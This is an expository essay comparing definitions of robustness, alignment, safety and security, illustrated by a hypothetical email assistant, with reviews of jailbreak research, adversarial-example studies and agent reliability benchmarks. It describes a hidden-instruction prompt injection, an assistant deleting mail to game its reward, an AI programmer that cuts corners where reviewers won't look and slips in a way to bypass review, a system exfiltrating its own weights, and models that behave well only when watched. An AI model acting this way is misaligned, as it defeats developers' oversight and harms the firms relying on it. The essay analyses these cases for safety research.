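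Shah and colleagues treat robustness as a set of methods that developers use against several kinds of risk. They want models to resist jailbreaks, to guard against misuse, and they want training that makes a model behave well across many situations, to guard against misalignment. They also recommend guarding against mistakes by making systems highly robust and testing them in settings where the stakes rise gradually.

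### The three mishaps compared

The table shows how each scheme classifies the mishaps with the email assistant. The second column gives the classification from *Pragmatic AI Safety* for comparison.

| Mishap | By location | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions in a stranger's message | Robustness | Security | Security, then safety | Misuse, if the stranger counts as a user |
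| B: unfamiliar date format | Robustness | Safety | Safety | Mistake |
| C: deleting mail to empty the inbox | Alignment | Safety | Safety | Misalignment |

Only Shah and colleagues put all three mishaps under different headings. This helps the firm because each mishap needs a different remedy. But the classification of mishap A depends on who counts as the user. Their main definition of misuse requires that "the user" gives the harmful instruction, and the assistant's user is the firm, which asked for nothing harmful. On a literal reading, mishap A looks like a mistake, since the assistant did not know that it was serving a thief. Yet they describe mistakes as cases with no adversary.

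Elsewhere in the paper they say that misuse occurs when "a human" deliberately uses the system to cause harm, which would include the stranger. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account for the public, uses the same broader wording. This wording fits the scheme's purpose better, because the firm needs protection from anyone who tries to deceive its assistant.

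Shah and colleagues write that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its parameters out of the developer's computers. When areas overlap in this way, they recommend combining the precautions from each.

### Curiosity and negligence

Intent is harder to use as a dividing line when attackers mean no harm. Qi and colleagues note that casual users sometimes feed a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. *Summon a demon and bind it*, an interview study of people who attack language models, catalogues 35 of their techniques and describes the activity as non-malicious, with curiosity and fun as strong motives. The study shows that many deliberate attacks come from people without malicious motives, but not that most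 attackers are harmless, because criminals have little reason to volunteer for such interviews.

Suppose two employees use the same jailbreak to get a threatening letter from their firm's assistant. One wants to send the letter, and the other is curious whether the jailbreak works. Lin and colleagues' descriptions conflict on whether the curious employee is a security concern. They count people who seek to "achieve unauthorized objectives" among adversaries, which covers anyone trying to get past a guardrail. But they also describe security as dealing with malicious actors who have harmful purposes, which excludes the curious employee. Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse also excludes that employee, because it requires an intention to cause harm.

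The two employees present the same problem to the engineer who has to fix the assistant, because the input is the same, the guardrail fails in the same way, and the log does not record why either of them typed it. The message example suggests a better test than malice, which is whether somebody is looking for inputs that make the defence fail. Eve defeats the checksum because she chooses her change with the checksum in mind, and she would defeat it just as easily if she did it for fun. By that test both employees are attackers, and both fall under adversarial robustness as researchers usually define it. Motive still matters for other purposes, such as deciding whom to discipline or predicting who will try again after the first failure.

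Negligence is also hard to classify by intent. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant suggested that negligent but unintended harm would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that calling harm from a company's product an "accident" does not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

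Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched those brakes off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. Nobody intended the death, so under Lin and colleagues' definitions this was a safety failure. That classification is correct, but it groups a deliberate decision to remove a protection with a sensor that fails in the rain.

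### A model that works against its developers

Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, agents of states and malicious insiders as adversaries, all of them human. They place AI systems that pursue misaligned objectives under safety, along with bugs and distribution shift. Qi and colleagues also place "rogue" AI under safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise discusses loss of control over AI under malfunctions.

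This classification makes sense if the model's behaviour is a fault that occurs regardless of who is checking, but less sense if the behaviour depends on the checks. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI programmer whose developers reward it for each piece of code they put into use. It learns to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more permissions, it slips in a weakness that lets it release code without any review. Random spot checks are a good way to estimate how often an honest programmer makes errors. This one behaves more like Eve than like noise, because it cuts corners where it expects nobody to look, so spot checks would tell the developers much less about it.

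Shah and colleagues therefore borrow an idea from computer security and recommend treating a possibly misaligned system as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be working for a rival. Developers would limit what it can reach and monitor what it does, in case they have failed to train it well. A firm would take the same precautions against a spy, even though here the threat comes from inside the system and nobody intended it.

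This approach requires a way to tell whether an AI system causes harm "knowingly". Shah and colleagues interpret the word very broadly. A system causes harm knowingly if it does so for an "intrinsic" reason that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict because it is present in the system or its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. If an assistant jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

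By this standard mishap C is misalignment, because the reason for the deletions, a reward for empty inboxes, was present in training. It does not matter whether the assistant knew the firm would object. But the definition also covers cases that look nothing like an adversary. Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment include a system that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups because of a statistical bias. The bank would need to correct the bias, and treating the system as an adversary would do little to help. Yet their summary gives "the AI is an adversary" as the main driver of misalignment.

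The test for knowledge also depends on location. To decide whether a reason is intrinsic, an assessor has to separate the system from its surroundings. Shah and colleagues draw that boundary widely enough to include the training process, so a faulty reward model counts as inside even though it is a separate program. They conclude that developers can assess misalignment on given inputs by examining the model alone, but that assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at how people use it.

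## The view that robustness is stability under any stated change, and how it differs from reliability

Many machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean that a system's behaviour holds steady when some particular thing changes. The change can come from an attacker, the weather or the system's own developers. Unlike classifying failures by location or intent, applying this definition doesn't require an assessor to find out where a failure began or whether anyone intended it.

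The word "robustness" means little unless a writer states which change the model should be stable under. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion was "ill-defined". They found two main branches of research, one on attacks and one on natural disturbances, such as the noise in a photograph taken in poor light. But the general definition they report fits neither branch, because it calls a model robust when its performance is insensitive to errors in its own parameters, which are inside the model wherever one draws the boundary.

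### Four things to specify

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a system "robust" is incomplete in the way that calling a town "near" is incomplete without saying what it is near to. A full claim has four parts. The *target* is what must stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

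d(T, T when M is set to m) ≤ α, for every m in D

Here D is the domain, m is any one state within it, α is the tolerance, and d is the distance between the target's original state and its state after the change. The claim is true if the target would stay within the tolerance after the change, whether or not anyone actually makes it.

The table fills in the four parts for the mishaps with the email assistant.

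| Part | A: hidden instructions | B: unfamiliar dates | C: deleted mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of invoices that go only to the right people | Share of appointments booked on the right day | Share of unread messages that the assistant keeps |
| Modifier | The text of incoming messages | The way customers write dates | The scores the assistant receives in training |
| Domain | Any message of up to 2,000 words | Every format in use where the firm has customers | Wrong scores on up to 5% of training examples |
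| Tolerance | No loss at all | One percentage point | One message in 1,000 |

*Pragmatic AI Safety* classes Mishap C as an alignment problem. In Freiesleben and Grote's account, it fits the same form as the other mishaps, because almost anything in the making and use of a model can serve as a modifier, provided it comes before the target. Their list of modifiers includes the amount of data, the training method and the choice of what to score. They add that little or no research exists on changes to how developers set up the task, because the influence of those choices is very hard to measure.

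Sometimes the model itself causes the change. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. It treats different groups fairly at first, but privileged applicants learn to game it, and after a few months it assigns higher interest rates to marginalised groups. The applicants are outside the model, but they changed their behaviour because of it. An assessor who sorts failures by whether they come from inside or outside the model would struggle to classify this one. Freiesleben and Grote consider it a robustness problem whether the failure is attributed to the model or to the applicants.

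The right tolerance for deviation depends on how the model is used. They would accept less from a model that helps doctors make decisions than from one that detects email from fraudulent academic publishers.

The measure of performance that is meant to stay stable also needs to be chosen with care. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and show that the same measure does not suit every system. A video filter for children should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. For a system that detects shoplifters, false alarms may be acceptable if they mean fewer missed thefts. If an update left the video filter's overall accuracy at 95% but made it block fewer cartoons and admit more violent videos, the filter would be robust in overall accuracy but not in the measure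 parents care about, which is how many harmful videos get through.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Reliability concerns the conditions people expect. Robustness concerns a departure from them, and there are two common ways to put that departure into mathematics.

Let f stand for the email assistant, x for a message and y for the correct response to it. The loss L(f(x), y) is 0 if the assistant responds correctly and 1 if it does not. The distribution P describes how often the firm expects each kind of message to arrive. E stands for the average.

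**Ordinary loss** = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

This measures reliability. An ordinary loss of 0.02 means that the assistant handles 98% of expected messages correctly.

For adversarial robustness, let S(x) be the set of variants an attacker may substitute for message x, including x itself. The set might contain every rewording that keeps the meaning.

**Attack loss** = E[the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ in S(x)], with (x, y) drawn from P

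For each message, the calculation finds the variant x′ on which the assistant does worst, then averages those worst results. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) models adversarial robustness this way, replacing the usual error with the maximum error over a predefined set of neighbouring inputs.

Under distribution shift, the messages stay the same but their mix changes. Let U be a set of distributions that resemble P, and let Q be any distribution in U.

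**Shift loss** = the largest value, for any Q in U, of E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

This follows from Freiesleben and Grote's account if the modifier is the distribution that the system meets in use.

One assistant can have three very different losses. Suppose 95% of the firm's messages come from domestic customers and 5% from abroad, and the assistant gets 1% of the domestic messages and 21% of the foreign ones wrong. Its ordinary loss is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. If the firm thinks the foreign share could rise as high as 25%, the shift loss is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 21% = 6%. If 30% of messages have at least one rewording that the assistant gets wrong, the attack loss is 30%.

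Freiesleben and Grote's definition compares each result with the starting point. The change in customers adds 4 percentage points to the loss, and the rewording adds 28. With a tolerance of 5 points, the assistant is robust to the change in customers but not to the rewording. An assistant that got half of all messages wrong under every condition would count as robust to both changes, because its loss would stay the same. Freiesleben and Grote therefore regard good performance in ordinary conditions as a precondition, and think it pointless to analyse the robustness of a model that lacks it.

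Researchers often treat attacks and distribution shift as different notions of robustness, as *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) does, but *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) covers both with one set of definitions. This is possible because an attacker who rewrites messages also changes the distribution that reaches the assistant. If U contains every distribution that such an attacker could produce, the shift loss equals the attack loss.

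### Six nines and a patient attacker

Engineers often count reliability in "nines". Hendrycks and Mazeika give the formula k = −log10(1 − p), where p is the probability of success and k is the number of nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures.

If the assistant fails on one message in a million, then 1 − p = 0.000001 and k = 6. A firm that receives 1,000 messages a day would expect a failure about once every two years and nine months, and might reasonably stop worrying.

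Now suppose an attacker finds a message that causes the failure and sends it repeatedly. The assistant fails every time, so p = 0 and k = −log10(1) = 0, down from six nines. This calculation quantifies the remark by Qi and colleagues about one-in-a-million failures.

The assistant is the same in both calculations and only the messages differ, so a number of nines describes a system together with the inputs it receives. If one message in 10,000 comes from the attacker and the rest are ordinary, the assistant fails on about 101 messages in a million, and its reliability falls from six nines to four.

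The attacker must first find the message. Guessing at random would take about a million attempts on average, and the firm might notice. But Freiesleben and Grote report that attacks which work on one model tend to work on others, so the attacker can search on a similar model without the firm seeing.

Qi and colleagues add that past records help more with accidents than with attacks. Accidental failures tend to stay fairly stable once people have identified them, so a large enough record gives good estimates of how often they will occur, apart from the occasional Black Swan. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a record of past attacks is less useful for predicting the next one.

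Freiesleben and Grote define robustness in terms of the worst case. Every state in the domain counts equally, however unlikely, so a single bad state makes a claim of robustness false. An estimate of uncertainty instead weights each state by its probability, so it may be reassuring even if the worst state would be devastating.

Worst-case measurement gives a failure that nobody will ever trigger the same weight as one that happens regularly. It also depends heavily on the set S(x), and if that set is too broad, every system fails. Testers can try only some of the variants in a large set, so the true attack loss may be higher than the one they measure.

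### Measurements of AI agents

The distinction between reliability and robustness is less clear in recent work on AI agents, which treats robustness as one part of reliability. In the most detailed study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) start from the classical engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a specified time under specified conditions. They argue that this definition does not yet carry over to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list all the tasks an agent will meet, and the software and data around it keep changing.

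They therefore measure four properties, drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes when conditions change
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, which they use narrowly for how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results

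Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other set, τ-bench, simulates customer service. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times.

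To measure robustness, they changed one thing at a time. They reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, made the agent's tools fail with 20% probability, and altered the format of the data the agent received, for example by reordering fields or writing dates differently. This last change is a mild version of mishap B. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

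Consistency of outcomes has a different formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores for all 15 agents.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
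|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Robustness to failing tools | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness overall | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but rewording the task caused more trouble. It had little effect on the airline tasks, where only a few actions are possible and an agent that slightly misreads a request often still chooses the right one. On GAIA, several models became much less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent which reads a question slightly differently may run a different web search and compound the mistake at each step. They also warn that their tests cover only some of the format changes that happen in practice, where a whole database may move to a new structure.

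The agent with the highest overall robustness, 0.99, also had the lowest consistency, 0.55, and completed only about half its tasks. Disturbing it made almost no difference because it was already erratic. The agent that got 16.7% of tasks right still scored 0.92 for robustness. Freiesleben and Grote foresaw this problem with models that perform badly to begin with, and it is a good reason to always read a robustness score alongside accuracy.

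A ratio of accuracies can also miss changes in behaviour. Suppose an assistant handles 80 of 100 messages correctly, and still gets 80 right after the wording is changed, but fails on 20 different messages. The ratio is 1, a perfect score, although the outcome has changed for 40 messages. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects more broadly that measuring robustness through ordinary task accuracy has no theoretical justification.

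The score is also an average over the rewordings, so it is not an attack loss. An agent could score 0.9 and still consistently fail on one phrasing. Rabanser and colleagues restricted the study to natural variation and incidental faults, excluding attacks. Robustness can therefore belong to reliability in their scheme, because customers do rephrase requests and servers do time out, and a sensible firm would count both among the conditions it expects.

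Other writers define robustness differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also makes robustness one dimension of reliability, and illustrates it with paraphrases, tool failures and mild shifts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes resistance to attacks such as prompt injection in robustness, along with resistance to faults, new environments and reworded prompts. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), an earlier white paper by engineers in aviation, rail and car-making, names robustness as one of seven main challenges but leaves cybersecurity out of its scope, so a system could have a robustness problem in this sense without facing an attacker.

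Over the 24 months of releases that Rabanser and colleagues studied, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. They calculated overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They left out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

An agent that never fails cannot fail erratically, so reliability might stop being an issue once agents are accurate enough. In *New Paper*, their own summary of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes work without supervision would need three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) before that happened. They expect each nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before. The best accuracy in the tracker is 80%, or 0.7 nines. The same agent would do better on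 a firm's routine email, because GAIA's designers picked tasks that AI systems found hard, but the figure shows how far a high benchmark score can be from the standards of an aircraft or a power station.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to NIST, argues that unreliability can also create a security problem without any attack. Its example is an agent that approves three refunds out of five. The agent does not enforce the refund policy, and a customer who is refused can just ask again. The customer may not know that this is a weakness, so the case is hard to classify for anyone who separates safety from security by intent.

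### What the definition no longer separates

*Pragmatic AI Safety* used the word "robustness" to distinguish external hazards from the model's own failures. A definition that admits any disturbance loses that distinction. If wrong scores in training can be a modifier, then correcting a reward model is robustness research, and all three mishaps at the firm are failures of robustness. A manager who heard only that the assistant "lacks robustness" would not know whether to ask for training against hostile messages or for better scoring.

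Tamponi and colleagues in effect reply to this. They accept that general definitions are too vague to test. "Small changes in input cause small changes in output" leaves open which changes and which outputs. Even "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too loose, because a model may cope with varied inputs in its own field and fail completely outside it. Their solution is to name the disturbance. A manager who reads "robust to instructions hidden in strangers' messages" can tell where the trouble comes from and what to test, and can see that "robust to errors in the training scores" is a matter for a different team. Anyone who cares where disturbances come from can still sort the named ones into external and internal.

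This works only if people name the disturbance, and Tocchetti and colleagues' survey suggests that they often do not.

A system's behaviour can be stable under a stated change and still be bad. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals at odds with what its user intends. For example, an assistant that deletes unread mail however the firm words its requests, and whichever tool fails, is very robust in that behaviour. Freiesleben and Grote mention a similar problem with some methods that explain a model by highlighting the parts of an image it relied on. These methods turned out to be robust to the specifics of the model, and an explanation that stays the same when the model changes cannot reveal much about the model. So even on this broad definition, a system can be robust without being aligned, because its behaviour can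 stay the same without being what people wanted.

The demand for a stated range of changes is harder to reconcile with the hazards that worried Hendrycks and colleagues most. They included Black Swans under robustness, and events that nobody has thought of can't be listed in advance. Widening the range to cover every possible change makes little sense, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, because every model's performance drops under some conditions. A claim of robustness in their sense therefore covers only the stated changes.

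A supplier that writes its own list of changes also has an incentive to choose easy ones. One supplier might test its assistant on messages with a single word replaced and report a robustness of 0.98, while another tests on fully rewritten messages and reports 0.85. The second assistant could well be the better one, so a firm choosing between them should compare the lists before the scores.

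## The view that every successful attack reveals a fault in the model

On the three views described so far, an attack can count as something that happens to a model, but on the fourth view a successful attack is always evidence about the model as well.

### The weakness that was already there

The argument takes both its premises from the 2004 taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues.

1. An external hazard makes a system fail only if the system has a vulnerability.
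2. A vulnerability is an internal fault.
3. So whenever an attack succeeds, the system already had an internal fault.

If this is right, mishap A had a cause inside the assistant, as mishap C did, and the firm can learn less from where the hazard came from than it seemed.

The same reasoning covers accidents. Avižienis and colleagues compare a break-in to radiation disturbing an unshielded computer, which lacked shielding before the radiation arrived. They call a fault dormant until something activates it, so an assistant that would obey a forged instruction has that fault from its first day in service, even if nobody sends a forgery for years.

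The first premise is weaker than it looks, because later in the same paper Avižienis and colleagues write only that external faults "usually" need a vulnerability. A burglar who smashes the firm's server with a hammer exploits no particular flaw, unless being breakable counts as one. If every susceptibility counts as a fault, the premise is true by definition and we learn nothing about the server from it. The argument is informative only when someone can describe the weakness independently of the attack that exposed it.

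The conclusion also concerns the system, which may include more than the model. Avižienis and colleagues note that developers sometimes leave a vulnerability in place deliberately, to save money or make a system easier to use. Suppose the firm dropped its approval step for attachments because the clerks found it tiresome. Mishap A would then have exploited a fault in the firm's assistant but not in the language model. Showing that attacks reveal faults in models requires evidence about what models learn.

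### Images that look mislabelled

The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. Changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object in a picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are vulnerable to such changes because they have learned patterns that do predict the right answer. Researchers had known about these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, for years, and many had regarded them as aberrations caused by quirks of the training data or by the huge number of ways an image can vary.

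They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[the smallest y · f(x + δ) for any permitted δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose one feature's average agreement with the label is 0.8 and another's is 0.3, and an attacker can lower either by 0.5. The first falls to 0.3 and remains useful, but the second falls to −0.2 and indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both because it doesn't account for attacks.

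To test whether such fragile features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until an existing classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole set, trained a new classifier on the altered pictures, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

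In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become "cats". The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on two standard collections of pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

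The classifier in the last row scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would label ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. This classifier must therefore have learned from the alterations, which contained faint patterns that the first classifier associated with cats. The same patterns occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

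On this account, training worked correctly and gave developers the accuracy they asked for, partly through patterns that no person would use. The nearest category in the 2004 taxonomy is the specification fault. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the result, suggests that people may miss these patterns because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. If so, it is debatable whether relying on them is a fault or only a difference from human vision that an attacker can use.

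### What later work confirmed and disputed

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) showed that not every attack works this way. He searched for alterations that fooled one classifier but not a group of others trained for the same task. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these alterations, the new classifiers scored under 3% on ordinary pictures, against 24% to 33% with the usual kind. The classifiers trained on his alterations had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, so the alterations carried no useful pattern.

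He also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones after mislabelling a tenth of them. A simple rule could have withstood very large changes to every pixel, but the network memorised the wrong labels, and a change about ninety times smaller could fool it. When he stopped training before the network had memorised those labels, it was robust. Here the vulnerability came from how the network learned, not from any fragile pattern in the pictures.

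The original team accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they explained their claim that fixing bugs would not be enough, because useful but fragile patterns would remain. They said they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs, or to blame the data alone.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) obtained a similar result without altering the pictures. A classifier trained only on another model's mistakes still did well on ordinary tests, and he concluded that the 2019 experiment was a special case of learning from errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this fits their explanation, since a model's mistakes also show which patterns it relies on.

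Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether the fragile patterns also help models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Across four training methods on CIFAR-10, models that learned only from robust features kept at least 79% of the usual accuracy, while those that learned only from fragile features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile patterns as shortcuts that suit one way of training, and conclude that the vulnerability lies in both the data and the model.

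Researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace much of the problem to how networks store what they learn. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to "cat", but together they add 0.5. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, but an attacker can do so on purpose.

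In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that training it against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this with the 2019 account. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the networks trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But he had made the weak features thirty times fainter, so an attack could easily overwhelm them, and the result may be less clear-cut in real models.

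These explanations differ on whether the weakness comes from the data, the training method or how the network stores features. But they all describe a weakness that existed before the attack, and the joint-cause argument depends on that.

### Two reasons why safety training fails

An attack on an image classifier makes it misjudge a picture, but a jailbroken language model may interpret a request correctly and answer it competently, even though its developers trained it to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*.

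Competing objectives are one reason jailbreaks succeed. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would go against the model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions. For example, an employee who wants a threatening letter might phrase the request so that the assistant's tendency to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse.

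The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a very wide range of text, but its safety training covers far fewer situations. It can therefore understand requests in forms that the safety training never included, and may answer them as if it had never had that training.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing attacks around each cause and trying them on the leading models of early 2023. One attack included instructions meant to create a conflict, and it stopped working when they reversed those instructions. One kind of disguised request often succeeded against GPT-4 but not against the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not interpret it, so greater ability had created a new weakness. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every attack based on role play, apparently because its developers had trained it against them, but other techniques worked on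 it.

They concluded that making models larger would not remove either cause. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers reward, and each new ability adds to what safety training has to cover. They recommended safeguards as sophisticated as the model, since a simple filter cannot flag a disguised request that it cannot decode.

Their evidence was indirect, because the companies did not disclose how they had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation in the success of attacks that combine several techniques, each of which the model could resist by itself.

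### The demand for good behaviour on every input

Mismatched generalisation sounds much like goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal from a correct training signal. If they are the same, a jailbreak shows that the model never had the goal its developers wanted. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* draws this conclusion. It considers only blatant requests, such as one for a nerve gas recipe. No trainer marked such a recipe as a good answer, so the training signal was right. The post argues that the model also knows the request is bad, even while jailbroken. It must therefore have learned a rule that produces refusals in familiar situations but is not the one its developers intended.

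The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* makes the related point that it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned, but that rewording a question it has refused can still get an answer. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) is more cautious. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to compare the intended safety goal with the goal the model acquired, and the acquired goal with the model's behaviour. A jailbreak could mean that the model acquired only a brittle version of the intended goal, or that it has a different goal and behaves safely only when it thinks it is being observed. Good behaviour in normal conditions cannot rule out either possibility, so the paper calls for a close match across many contexts.

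Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that a model is aligned only if it behaves as intended on every possible input. Every robustness failure would then be an alignment failure by definition, and the distinction between them would disappear.

Whether a failure is evidence of a bad goal depends on what the model understood. The nerve gas recipe is fairly strong evidence, if the model recognises the request as harmful. Mishap A is much weaker evidence, because the model may have been mistaken about who was giving the orders. If a loyal bank clerk pays out on a perfect forgery, nobody would infer that the clerk wanted to rob the bank. When an image classifier labels a dog as a cat, the error is even weaker evidence about goals.

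Such a strict standard also has little practical use. If one misleading message in a billion is enough to make an assistant "misaligned", the word applies equally to an assistant that believes a rare forgery and to one that deletes the firm's mail every week, and the firm would need other words to distinguish them. A more workable version treats alignment as a matter of degree, measured by how far a request can depart from the training before the good behaviour stops.

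*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that a system could be aligned but easy to exploit, and that such a system would not necessarily be dangerous. The organisation was more worried about weaknesses in the helper models that developers use to train or check a main system, because these weaknesses could leave the main system misaligned. On this account, alignment and robustness are different properties, though alignment can depend on robustness.

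### Two necessary causes and their remedies

If an attack succeeds only when there is both an attacker and a vulnerability, its success is evidence of both, and the joint-cause argument gives no reason to treat the vulnerability as the real cause. A fire likewise needs both fuel and a spark, but it would be odd to conclude that every fire reveals a fault in the fuel, or that clearing dry brush and repairing faulty wiring are the same job.

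Avižienis and colleagues classify the use of an exploit separately from the software flaw it targets. They treat the use of the exploit as an external, malicious fault that occurs while the system is in service. The flaw is typically an internal fault that a developer introduced by mistake.

The firm can reduce either cause without changing the other. In the earlier calculation, shutting down a criminal group and training the assistant each reduced successful attacks on its own. The two measures require different people and skills, and either can fail while the other works.

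Research on image recognition also supports the point that a beaten defence can still prevent accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a finding that a defence which no longer stopped deliberate attacks still helped considerably with ordinary disturbances to the images. Someone who judged the whole model by the successful attack might have discarded that protection.

The definition in *Pragmatic AI Safety* sorts problems by where the hazard comes from, not by where engineers must fix them, so its defenders can accept most of the joint-cause argument. The argument does refute a cruder version of the definition, in which robustness deals with the world outside the model and alignment deals with the model itself.

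The reply works less well when a single repair serves both purposes. Reducing superposition in an image classifier would make it harder to fool without changing anyone's account of its goals. But Wei and colleagues suggest that resolving competing objectives may require building human values into a model from the earliest stage of training, which someone worried about its goals might also recommend. If the firm's supplier did this, and the assistant then refused to write a threatening letter however an employee worded the request, *Pragmatic AI Safety* would count the improvement as robustness because the hazard was the employee. Yet the training might have worked by changing what the assistant aims to do.

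## Whether resisting attack is a separate ability from having good goals

The definition in *Pragmatic AI Safety* treats robustness and alignment as different properties with different remedies. If that is right, a developer should be able to improve one while the other stays the same or gets worse. On the strictest version of the view that attacks reveal faults, a model that gives in to an attack never had the right goals, so resistance to attack and good behaviour should rise and fall together. Researchers who divide problems by intent would mostly expect the two to change independently. Those who define robustness as stability under a stated change would measure each change separately to find out.

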